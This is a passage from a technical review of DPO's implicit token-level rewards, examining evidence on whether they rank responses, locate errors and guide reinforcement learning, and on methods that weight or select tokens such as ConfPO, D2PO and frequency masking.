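Suppose every rejected response has two features, a wrong number and a wordy phrasing. With 100 such pairs and $\lambda = 1$, the uncertainty is 0.10 for the two features together but 0.71 for the wrong number alone. The uncertainty for the wrong number would stay above 0.70 even with a million more similar pairs, but it would fall to 0.14 if half of the 100 pairs differed only in the number. A language model learns its own features, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but more data of the same kind still cannot resolve this ambiguity.

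Researchers have tried using the token rewards to rank whole responses, locate errors, and train other models. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. Ranking depends only on each response's total reward, so the concentrated and spread policies in the marathon example rank that pair equally well, although only the concentrated one picks out "52". Token rewards can also help train another model simply because they arrive earlier than a single score at the end would, even if some fall on the wrong tokens.

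### Ranking math solutions by their steps

The implicit token rewards should do best at ranking whole responses, because the DPO loss trains that ranking directly. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) used them to choose among solutions to math problems. (This is a different group from the one that described gradient entanglement.) They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 math questions, each with eight generated solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was right. To score each step of a new solution, they added up the implicit rewards of its tokens. They call the trained model an implicit process reward model because it learned to score steps without step labels.

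For each of 500 test problems, the model scored the steps of 4, 16 or 64 candidate solutions and chose the solution whose lowest step score was highest. Averaged over the three models that generated the candidates, the DPO version chose correctly 50.4% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the untrained Llama model, which scored steps by their log-probabilities, and 47.8% for a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd labels each step by generating continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer, so it needed about 38 times as much computation as an implicit model trained with cross-entropy loss instead of DPO.

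Yuan and colleagues also proved that the implicit rewards up to any point in a response add up to

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

where $r$ is the total implicit reward of the complete response and the average runs over the reference model's continuations. This value always lies between the average and the maximum of $r$. If half the continuations have a total of 2 and the other half 0, it is 1.43 when $\beta$ is 1 and 1.97 when $\beta$ is 0.05, the setting in their experiments. But the identity holds for any two language models, including badly trained ones. It shows that the step scores forecast the model's own final score, and a wrong final score would have equally consistent forecasts.

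Other results in the same study suggest that a model can rank solutions well without assigning credit to the right tokens. Leaving out the reference model when scoring solutions caused little or no loss of accuracy, although it changes the token scores drastically. For example, a token with a probability of 0.01 under both models has a log-ratio of 0 but a log-probability of −4.6. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, though Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels are noisy and that their training method may not have made the best use of them. The DPO model's skill at ranking also didn't carry over to solving problems, and its own accuracy on the test problems fell from 45.2% before training to 25.8% after.

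### Ranking paraphrases and translations

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favorable result. They compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which adds a linear layer that turns the hidden state at the end of the response into a score. Both kinds started from the same language model and trained on the same pairs with the same loss.

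Their theory describes how training on one pair changes the score of another response when the hidden states are held fixed. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to $\langle \bar h,\, h_w - h_l \rangle$, where $\bar h$ is the other response's hidden state and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are those of the training pair. Two responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so their scores move together even if they share no words.

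The implicit model's change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in the training response. Each term is an inner product of hidden states multiplied by a coefficient. If the tokens at the two positions are $u$ and $v$, and the model's predicted distributions there are $q$ and $p$, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[u = v] - p_u - q_v + \langle p, q \rangle$$

Terms from the chosen response count positively and those from the rejected response negatively. Suppose the model assigns "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.5 each in both contexts. The coefficient is then 0.5 if the tokens match and −0.5 if they differ. When the hidden states are similar, training on "yes" in a chosen response therefore lowers the reward for "sure". Most coefficients in the displacement experiments were positive, but a negative one is most likely when words are interchangeable.

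Razin and colleagues proved that if every response is a single token, the implicit reward model ranks pairs of tokens unseen in training with exactly 50% accuracy. As at any first diverging token, DPO's logit gradient is zero for every token outside the pair, so training does nothing to separate two unseen tokens. They also proved that an explicit reward model can do better if the hidden states reflect meaning.

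One controlled experiment trained explicit and implicit reward models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had the preference backwards for almost every paraphrase.

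Larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
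| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward models did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did better when trained on chat and tested on math and code, so the word "poor" in the title does not apply everywhere. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, similar to the one Swamy and colleagues proposed. An implicit reward model is also a generator, so it might rank badly because writing a correct answer is harder than recognizing one. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model, but generated no correct routes. Learning to rank therefore doesn't require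 learning to generate, although the difficulty of generation may still affect how good a policy DPO produces.

The study measured only rankings of complete responses. Each ranking compares sums of token rewards, so a model that ranks by wording must assign some rewards to the wrong tokens, but the accuracy figures don't show which tokens those are.

### Locating errors in single examples

Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview, in which the writer was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. They changed the offer to $250,000 and the position to a management one, then colored each token by its implicit reward under Pythia 2.8B, trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. The tokens in both false statements stood out, and the rewards elsewhere changed little. The rewards remained sensible after the false salary, including at the second error. Rafailov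 and colleagues think this could mean that the model can combine lessons from separate training examples.

They call the result qualitative and say it needs a larger study. The main doubt is that the rewards may have marked tokens for being improbable rather than for being wrong. A salary that contradicts the post is both false and improbable, and tokens with low confidence have larger gradients, so their log-ratios tend to move further whether or not they are wrong. Inserting a true but unusual detail into the same summary would help separate the two explanations.

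Two later papers show examples where the rewards look much less informative. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO's token rewards with those of a new method, DPO-BMC, on one pair of responses. DPO's rewards were nearly uniform, though they identified some of the errors. Jiang and colleagues attribute the uniformity to DPO's plain sum over tokens, which they say assumes that every token contributes equally. But the terms in a sum can be very unequal, as they are for the concentrated policy in the marathon example.

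Their data preparation deals with the ambiguity more directly. They have GPT-4 correct only the undesirable parts of the rejected response, using the original chosen response as a guide, and the result becomes the new chosen response. The two responses then differ in little except the errors, so a wordy phrasing no longer accompanies every wrong number.

Jiang and colleagues also found that, during DPO training on these pairs, the model usually gave low probability to the first token of a wrong passage and higher probability to the tokens after it. The later tokens follow naturally once the error has begun. Even good token rewards may therefore mark the beginning of an error more clearly than the rest of it.

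The other example is a grade-school math problem from the GSM8K dataset. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, found that DPO gave its largest rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution, and little to the dollar amounts that decided the answer. These line-break rewards partly cancel in the margin, so they may do little harm to ranking, but they don't help locate the mistake.

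Chen and colleagues give two reasons for such misplaced rewards. First, DPO ties a token's reward to the probability of generating it, and a model can be confident and wrong. This reason fits log-probabilities better than log-ratios, because a token whose probability didn't change in training has a log-ratio of zero however confident the model is. Second, the reference model adds noise and can produce outliers.

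A third possible reason is that a token's log-ratio has an upper limit. Since no probability can exceed 1, the log-ratio cannot exceed minus the logarithm of the token's reference probability. If the reference model gives a correct number a probability of 0.98, the number's log-ratio cannot exceed 0.02. For a line break with a reference probability of 0.5, the limit is 0.69. In a worked solution, the right number often has a reference probability close to 1 once the calculation is written out, so even a perfectly trained DPO model cannot give it a large positive reward. Negative rewards have no such limit.

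All three papers rely on a handful of examples. The choice of training checkpoint could also matter, because *Se-DPO* found that the ranking of tokens by implicit reward shifts during training.

### Locating errors in labeled solutions

Several papers from 2026 use a stricter test, ProcessBench, which contains solutions to math problems with a label for the first wrong step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that the labels stop there because later steps inherit the mistake, and it is unclear whether a step that follows logically from a false one is correct.

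A reward model must locate the first wrong step or mark the whole solution correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes the F1 score as the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that always answers "no error" scores zero. A model that marks about 80% of correct solutions as correct but locates only 14% of the errors scores 23.8.

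An implicit process reward model in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) has the same score, although its two accuracies may differ. Its F1 score ranged from 16.9 to 30.3 across four groups of problems when each step was judged by the sum of all log-ratios from the start of the solution to the end of that step. Using only the log-ratios inside the step raised the average to 25.4. The Q-function reading could explain the improvement, because the running total estimates how promising the solution is so far, while the sum over one step estimates how much that step changed this. A mistake early in a very promising solution could cause a large drop without making the total negative.

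The low scores may partly reflect a badly placed cutoff. The evaluation converts each sum to a probability with the sigmoid function, so a probability of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of zero. But by the expected-KL identity, the average log-ratio is negative even on text that the reference model generates, so a cutoff at zero could mark many correct steps as wrong. A test that compared steps only within the same solution would avoid this problem.

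Step labels appear to help with this task. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the best overall result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on labeled steps at large scale, while a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1 score. Yuan and colleagues found that step labels added nothing when the task was to choose among complete solutions. The two findings are compatible because a model can identify a bad solution without locating the error.

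### Training another model with the token rewards

The third job is to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. In conventional RLHF, developers usually train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. Zhong and colleagues replaced this with Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which first trains a model $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ with DPO and then gives the PPO policy a reward at every token:

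$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The first term is DPO's implicit token reward, scaled by $\beta_1$, and the second is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. The last token also receives a score for the whole response from a small reward model with one billion parameters. This score keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

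The experiments with RTO used Llama-3-8B and the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and style-controlled scores on Arena-Hard.

| Method | When the DPO reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | No PPO stage | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO | Not used | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | At every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO by sentence | At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
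| RTO delayed | At the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Shaping only | At every token, then subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The comparison with PPO is somewhat confounded, because RTO's reward comes from two trained models and PPO's came from a single reward model with eight billion parameters. The delayed version is a better control. It has the same total reward as RTO, so RTO's lead of 6 to 7 points over it must come from when the reward arrives.

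The version in the last row subtracts DPO's total reward at the final token, so the rewards over the whole response add up to only the small reward model's score. It did about as well as RTO, which shows that DPO's total hardly matters. This version is an exact case of reward shaping, with the running total of DPO rewards as the potential. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO rewards help mainly by guiding the policy during training. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

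These results show that the token rewards are useful, but not that they are on the right tokens. Shaping cannot change the best policy even if the rewards are wrong, and any early feedback might speed up learning. Shuffling the DPO rewards among the tokens of each response would be a sharper test, because it keeps their total and density but changes which tokens receive them.

Zhong and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for token rewards. If a vocabulary has two tokens and responses are ten tokens long, finding the best response from whole-response scores may require trying all 1,024 possible responses. With token rewards, four attempts are enough if the best response has a probability of at least one half under the model that defines the rewards. But this assumes that the learner receives the true token rewards, which finite preference data may not provide. Zhong and colleagues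 mention that others have since used implicit rewards in reinforcement learning, including Cui and colleagues (2025) in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME).

### A separate model for token rewards

Chen and colleagues propose to stop using the policy as a reward model. Their Q-function reward model (Q-RM) is a separate network that gives each token a score $Z$ and does not generate text. Its training loss is

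$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\bar Z_w - \bar Z_l) - \gamma\big)$$

where $\bar Z_w$ and $\bar Z_l$ are the average scores in the chosen and rejected responses, and $\gamma$ is a fixed margin of 2. They derive this loss from the same theory as token-level DPO. To avoid computing scores for the whole vocabulary at every position, they drop the term that makes probabilities add up to 1, arguing that it is negligible when the best policy is almost certain of each token.

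The derivation gives no more theoretical reason to expect correct token credit from Q-RM than from DPO. Q-RM's loss, like DPO's, depends only on a summary of each response, in this case the average token score. Adding 5 to one token's score and subtracting 5 from the next leaves that average unchanged, and without the normalizing term, even complete data would not rule out such a change. If Q-RM assigns credit better, it must be because of how the network generalizes.

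Chen and colleagues built their math data by sampling 108 answers to each question from nine models and pairing correct answers with incorrect ones. All the reward models started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives the resulting policies' math accuracy, averaged over the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, and their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO.

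| Reward | Math, PPO | Math, REINFORCE | AlpacaEval 2, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 46.7 | 48.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 |
| DPO token rewards | 48.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 | 24.5 |
| Q-RM | 52.6 | 53.3 | 26.1 | 27.1 |

Compared with a single score, DPO's token rewards did slightly better with PPO and slightly worse with REINFORCE. On math, neither algorithm with DPO's rewards matched the 49.0% reached by the policy that DPO trained directly. These results are much less encouraging than RTO's. One possible reason is that RTO adds a separate score for the whole response. Another is that Chen and colleagues rescaled all rewards to have a mean of zero across each batch. With token rewards, this adds the same constant to every token, so the change in a response's total depends on its length.

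The study also shows that ranking accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a model does the other two jobs. On held-out GSM8K pairs, both the single-score model and DPO's summed rewards picked the better response more often than Q-RM did, but training with Q-RM produced the better policy. Accurate step labels did not guarantee a better policy either. On MATH, PPO reached 31.6% with Q-RM, but at most 28.2% with a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset of math solutions whose steps people labeled by hand.

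## Evidence that a few tokens carry most of the signal

Researchers who weight or select tokens in DPO usually argue that a few tokens carry most of the preference signal. "Signal" can mean four things here, and each meaning has to be tested differently.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A few tokens have the largest gradients | Compute each token's gradient during training |
| A few tokens have the largest implicit rewards | Compare the tokens' log-ratios after training |
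| A few tokens contain the information that predicts the label | Hide the other tokens and try to predict the label |
| Training on a few tokens is enough | Leave the others out of the loss and test the resulting model |

None of these claims implies the others. In "A marathon is 52 kilometres long", the first word has the largest gradient because the two responses diverge there, but the information about the error is in "52". Training only on "long" could still be enough to fit the labels if most rejected answers in the dataset are both wrong and wordy. Papers on this topic also use "few" to mean anything from under 2% of the tokens to half of them.

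### Gradients and low-confidence tokens

*ConfPO* measured the norm of each token's gradient in ten sampled sentences, using a Llama-3-8B model. Most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones, in both chosen and rejected responses. Throughout training, the norm had a strong negative rank correlation with token confidence. Ten sentences is a small sample, but the result is expected, because the gradient at the logits has an L1 norm of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability.

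In a made-up response of ten tokens, for example, six have a confidence of 0.95, two have 0.5 and two have 0.2, so the average is 0.71. The four tokens below the average account for 90% of the summed norms.

*ConfPO* connects a token's gradient to how much information it carries through surprisal theory, a theory of reading in which less predictable words carry more information. But a surprising word does not necessarily indicate which response is better, as the irrelevant remark in the "12" and "13" example showed.

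More direct evidence comes from three training runs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. The runs trained on all tokens, only tokens with above-average confidence, or only tokens with below-average confidence. Training on high-confidence tokens brought little or no improvement on AlpacaEval 2 and sometimes made the model worse, while training on low-confidence tokens beat training on all tokens. This supports the claim that a subset of tokens is enough for training.

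The runs show less clearly which tokens carry the information. In all three, the rewards of the selected tokens ranked the training pairs with high accuracy after training. The high-confidence tokens therefore contained enough information to tell chosen from rejected responses, although the model may have memorized those pairs.

The resulting method, also called ConfPO, selects a token if its confidence is no higher than the average in its own response:

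$$s_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \le \tau\big], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The SimPO version averages the log-probabilities of the selected tokens, and the DPO version adds up their log-ratios. The rule needs no extra model or computation. It selected about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end.

Because each response has its own threshold, shared openings no longer always cancel. If the thresholds are 0.70 for the chosen response and 0.65 for the rejected one, a shared word with a confidence of 0.68 counts only in the chosen response.

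The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Loss | All tokens | Low-confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | SimPO | 27.1 | 28.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SimPO | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | SimPO | 27.0 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Base | DPO | 18.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | DPO | 25.4 | 29.4 |

ConfPO's gains over SimPO are modest, given that the raw win rates have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Some of the raw gains also come from longer answers. For Llama-3-8B-Base, the raw win rate rose by 7 points, but the answers became about 50% longer. The SimPO runs used previously published settings, while ConfPO's settings were tuned separately.

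The gains over DPO are larger but harder to interpret, because the DPO models were public checkpoints that another group had trained. The DPO version of ConfPO also drops more than half the terms from a sum without rescaling it, so its margin may grow more slowly.

A control run that selected the same share of tokens at random scored 23.3 for Mistral-7B-Base and 24.0 for Llama-3-8B-Base. These scores are 3 to 4 points worse than SimPO on all tokens, so using fewer tokens does not help by itself. But a random 40% of the tokens keeps only about 40% of the summed gradient norms, while the low-confidence tokens in the example above keep 90%. A control that matched the size of the gradient would be more informative. Without one, the results may mean only that training can leave out tokens that contributed very little to the gradient.

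The exact cutoff doesn't seem to matter much. A fixed cutoff of 0.6 and one at the geometric mean of the probabilities each did slightly better than SimPO on both base models.

### Outlier tokens and large implicit rewards

The best evidence that implicit rewards are concentrated in a few tokens comes from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, which counted tokens with very negative log-ratios after DPO training on UltraFeedback.

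| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens examined | 58,655 | 55,261 |
| Share with a log-ratio below −2 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Average log-ratio of these outliers | −4.09 | −5.90 |
| Average log-ratio of all tokens | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Lowest log-ratio | −22.6 | −57.4 |

Multiplying these averages by the token counts shows that the outliers account for about 68% of the net fall in log-probability in both models. This figure somewhat exaggerates how unusual they are, because increases at other tokens cancel part of the fall. If Mistral's log-ratios followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the tokens below −2 would still account for 44% of the net fall. The size of the outliers is better evidence that they are unusual, because on a bell curve they would average about −2.4 for Mistral and −2.6 for OLMo, much closer to zero than the values in the table.

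Many outliers are ordinary tokens. The most common ones in Mistral were full stops, line breaks, "the", commas and "a". Function words, punctuation and whitespace together made up 36% of the outliers in Mistral and 40% in OLMo. Without knowing how common such tokens are in the same responses, we can't say whether they are overrepresented. But many tokens with large negative rewards are clearly not words a reader would object to.

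*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* suggests that these tokens move so far because very unlikely tokens dominate the gradient. As explained earlier, though, they dominate only tokens the model is nearly sure of. The paper makes this argument about its penalty term, which pushes every token in the pair in the same direction, so when the pair's combined probability has fallen, the penalty mainly raises the outliers.

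In DPO itself, the argument could explain outliers in rejected responses but not in chosen ones, which the loss pushes up.

A large implicit reward can also be noise. *Se-DPO* estimated the noise at each token from how much its implicit reward varied over the second half of training. This variance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the entropy of the reference model's prediction, so rewards tended to vary more where the reference model was less certain about the next token.

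Chen and colleagues found that DPO gave large rewards to line breaks in a math solution, and *Se-DPO* attributes such results to the early stage of training. The outlier counts cast doubt on that explanation, because line breaks were still among the most common outliers in models that had finished training.

### Training on the beginning of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of token position by training models on only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in each response of a preference dataset. The reward model scores in the table are from RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The last row gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO.

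| Training | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Skywork data | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Reward model, RLHFlow data | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| Reward model, human-written SHP data | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
| DPO, Skywork data | 24.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 21.1 |

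Training on half of each response worked about as well as training on all of it, and 40% was nearly as good. But accuracy in some categories changed much more than the total. With 40% of each Skywork response, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning and fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on chat. The improvement on the RLHFlow data also came entirely from reasoning.

The DPO result is weaker than it looks because training on full responses raised the model's score by only 3.4 points, from 21.5, and training on a quarter of each response didn't raise it at all. Differences of a few tenths of a point on 805 prompts are weak evidence that training on half of each response is better than training on all of it.

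Language models wrote most of the responses in these datasets, and they write from left to right, which could make the opening unusually informative. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SHP, where people wrote both the responses and the preferences. The reward model lost only 3 points when it had a quarter of each response. A DPO-trained model's implicit rewards also remained fairly accurate on SHP when summed over only the beginning of each response. Qi and colleagues did not train a policy with DPO on this dataset.

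These experiments show that the first half of a response contains most of the information needed to predict the label. They don't show that it contains more than the second half, because no model was trained on second halves alone. A careless answer is probably careless throughout, so either half might be enough. Also, 40% of a 300-token response is 120 tokens, which is not a small number. If the cut removes the same percentage from both responses, the longer one stays longer, so a model can still learn a preference for length.

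Qi and colleagues warn that truncation may improve benchmark scores while moving a model further from what people value, and they do not recommend it as a way to align models.

### Giving later tokens less weight

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, keep the whole response but reduce each token's weight with its position. The margin in their method, D2PO, is

$$m = \sum_{t \in y_w} \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \sum_{t \in y_l} \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

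With $\gamma = 0.98$, the setting they recommend, the weight is 0.36 at position 50, 0.13 at position 100 and 0.02 at position 200.

Two observations motivated this design. In three model families, the KL divergence between a model and its DPO-trained version was largest near the start of the response and then declined. In 1,000 samples, token confidence rose with position, to as much as 0.9, which leaves less room for improvement in later tokens.

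Shao and colleagues trained three models on responses the models had generated themselves. Using D2PO instead of DPO raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from 47.6% to 53.5% for Llama-3-8B, from 53.4% to 59.7% for Gemma-2-9B, and from 53.3% to 62.1% for Mistral-NeMo-12B. In 200 comparisons of the two Gemma models' answers, human judges preferred the D2PO model's answer in 116 and the DPO model's in 48.

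But position may not be the main reason. Shao and colleagues count positions from the start of the prompt, so after a 100-token prompt, the first response token has a weight of 0.13. Every later weight shrinks by the same factor, as if $\beta$ were 0.013 for that pair instead of 0.1. When they started the decay at the response instead, D2PO still beat DPO, but it did much worse than with the default.

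A smaller $\beta$ can improve DPO without position weights. On Arena-Hard, the Gemma model scored 56.7 with DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.1, 65.2 with DPO at 0.01, and 66.4 with D2PO. Lowering $\beta$ therefore closed 8.5 of the 9.7 points between DPO at 0.1 and D2PO. This comparison covers only one model and one benchmark, but it suggests that a good part of D2PO's advantage comes from smaller weights overall.

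Their theoretical argument points the same way. It bounds how far a policy falls short of the best one. If $H$ is the length of a response, $S$ the sum of the weights, and $\delta$ the average distance between the two policies' token predictions, the bound is proportional to

$$H - S + S^2\delta$$

For a fixed $\delta$ of 0.01 and a length of 300, the bound is lowest when $S$ is 50, almost exactly the sum that $\gamma = 0.98$ gives. The bound depends on $\gamma$ only through the total weight, so it doesn't require early tokens to be more informative.

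Shao and colleagues also tried setting $\gamma$ slightly above 1, which gives later tokens more weight. Most results were a little worse than DPO's, and one Gemma run collapsed. They conclude that emphasizing later tokens is harmful. But a $\gamma$ of 1.02 gives the token at position 300 a weight of 380, so these runs also had far larger weights overall. Reversing the order of the original weights would be a fairer test because it would keep their total the same.

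Another variant gives full weight to the first part of the response and no weight to the rest. With it, the Gemma model scored 54.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.4 on Arena-Hard, slightly above DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.1 (53.4 and 56.7) and well below D2PO. This is consistent with the truncation experiments, which suggest that the opening can be enough, but it doesn't justify discarding the rest.

### Whether openings matter in themselves

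An opening could predict the label because it contains what the annotator judged, or because it makes a particular continuation likely. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and one response begins "I can't help" and the other "Sure, here is". The annotator objects to the instructions that follow "Sure, here is" rather than to those words, but the words make the instructions likely.

Large implicit rewards near the start fit both explanations, because an implicit reward can fall on the token that determines the outcome, as in the earlier example with tokens A and B.

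An experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the idea that the opening of a response determines the rest. They generated the first part of each response with a DPO-trained model and the remainder with its reference model. At the same KL divergence from the reference model, these responses scored higher on a separate reward model than responses generated by blending the two models at every token. The reference model could apparently continue well from a good opening. If this is why the opening matters, training on it can be very effective even when the annotators cared more about the later text.

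DPO's gradient may also be larger at the start of a response for reasons unrelated to the annotators. Many pairs diverge within the first few words, and the first diverging token always receives the full gradient.

The importance of openings probably varies by task, since a worked calculation can begin correctly and still get the last number wrong. *ConfPO* also found that its low-confidence tokens were spread almost evenly across the response, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in confidence that Shao and colleagues observed. Most of that rise may happen within the first few dozen tokens, which are a small part of a long response.

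A direct test would attach the chosen response's opening to the rejected response's ending, and the reverse, and ask people to judge the results.

### Frequent words

Saini and colleagues select tokens by how frequent they are. They started from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. With the Qwen models' tokenizer, 69 token types make up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. They count shared tokens by taking the smaller of each type's counts in the two responses. The marathon pair shares two tokens, "is" and "kilometres".

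The concentration is weaker in UltraFeedback, which supplied the prompts for their training runs. Depending on the tokenizer, 50 to 53 types make up 36% to 41% of its tokens and about half of the shared tokens. This overlap is still greater than frequency alone would produce. The frequent types covered 49% of the shared tokens, while random sets of types with the same total number of occurrences covered 37% on average.

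A word that appears in both chosen and rejected responses can still be informative if it is more common in one of them, so Saini and colleagues also measured each word type's association with chosen or rejected responses. They estimated the association on one set of UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on another. It carried over four to five times as strongly for less frequent types as for more frequent ones, but it was very small in both groups, as one might expect from counting words without their context.

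For their main evidence about information, they removed some of the tokens from held-out HH-RLHF pairs and had PairRM, a model trained to compare answers, rank what was left. The table shows how often its rankings matched the human labels.

| Text that PairRM compared | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% |
| Without the frequent tokens | 61.4% |
| Without the same number of random tokens | 56.7% |
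| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |

The second and third rows show that deleting frequent tokens did less damage than deleting the same number of tokens at random, so frequent tokens affect PairRM's output less on average.

The last row is harder to interpret. A fragment of "the", "is" and a few commas is unlike PairRM's normal input, so the near-chance accuracy may mean only that the model could not process it. Deletion also changes the context of every remaining word, so the drop from 67.8% to 61.4% could reflect either lost information or damaged grammar. Finally, the test measures what predicts a label and does not show what a policy learns when those tokens are missing from its loss.

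### Masking frequent tokens during training

The method itself, anisotropic DPO (ADPO), deletes no text. It counts token types in the first 4,000 training pairs, without regard to which response the annotator preferred, and gives a weight of zero to every type that makes up more than 0.2% of the tokens. This removes about 50 types:

$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t \in y_w} w(y_{w,t})\,a_{w,t} - \sum_{t \in y_l} w(y_{l,t})\,a_{l,t}\right], \qquad w(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(v) > 0.002 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

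Here $a$ is a token's log-ratio and $f(v)$ is the frequency of its type. The masked tokens stay in the context, and their probabilities can still change through the shared parameters.

The mask also changes the coefficients of the tokens it keeps. Suppose the frequent tokens and the other tokens each contribute 1 to the margin of a pair. The pair factor is 0.119 with all tokens in the loss and 0.269 with the frequent ones masked, so the coefficient on every remaining token more than doubles.

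Saini and colleagues suggest that masking the frequent tokens may reduce gradient entanglement. At several checkpoints of an ordinary DPO run, they computed the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses with and without these tokens. Masking lowered the average cosine between the two gradients at every checkpoint. The chosen response loses probability when this cosine exceeds $\|a\|/\|b\|$, the ratio of the chosen gradient's norm to the rejected gradient's norm, so a lower cosine helps only if masking does not also lower that ratio. They treat the result as a diagnostic and do not claim that masking cures entanglement in general.

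Compared with DPO, ADPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Arena-Hard scores rose by 1.3 and 1.6 points, respectively. The next table gives the Llama model's AlpacaEval 2 score with different masks.

| Types left out of the loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.43 |
| About 25 most frequent | 48.15 |
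| About 50 most frequent (ADPO) | 53.06 |
| About 100 most frequent | 42.70 |
| 50 of middling frequency | 49.72 |
| 50 of low frequency | 49.55 |
| 50 at random | 50.18 |
| None, but frequent types get smaller weights | 50.62 |

Masking the 25 most frequent token types made the model worse than plain DPO, and masking 100 made it much worse. If frequent tokens mainly diluted the signal, masking 25 should have brought part of the gain. Reducing the weights of frequent types gradually made almost no difference. The gain appears at only one of three thresholds, so it looks more like a result of tuning, or of variation between runs, than a general property of frequent words.

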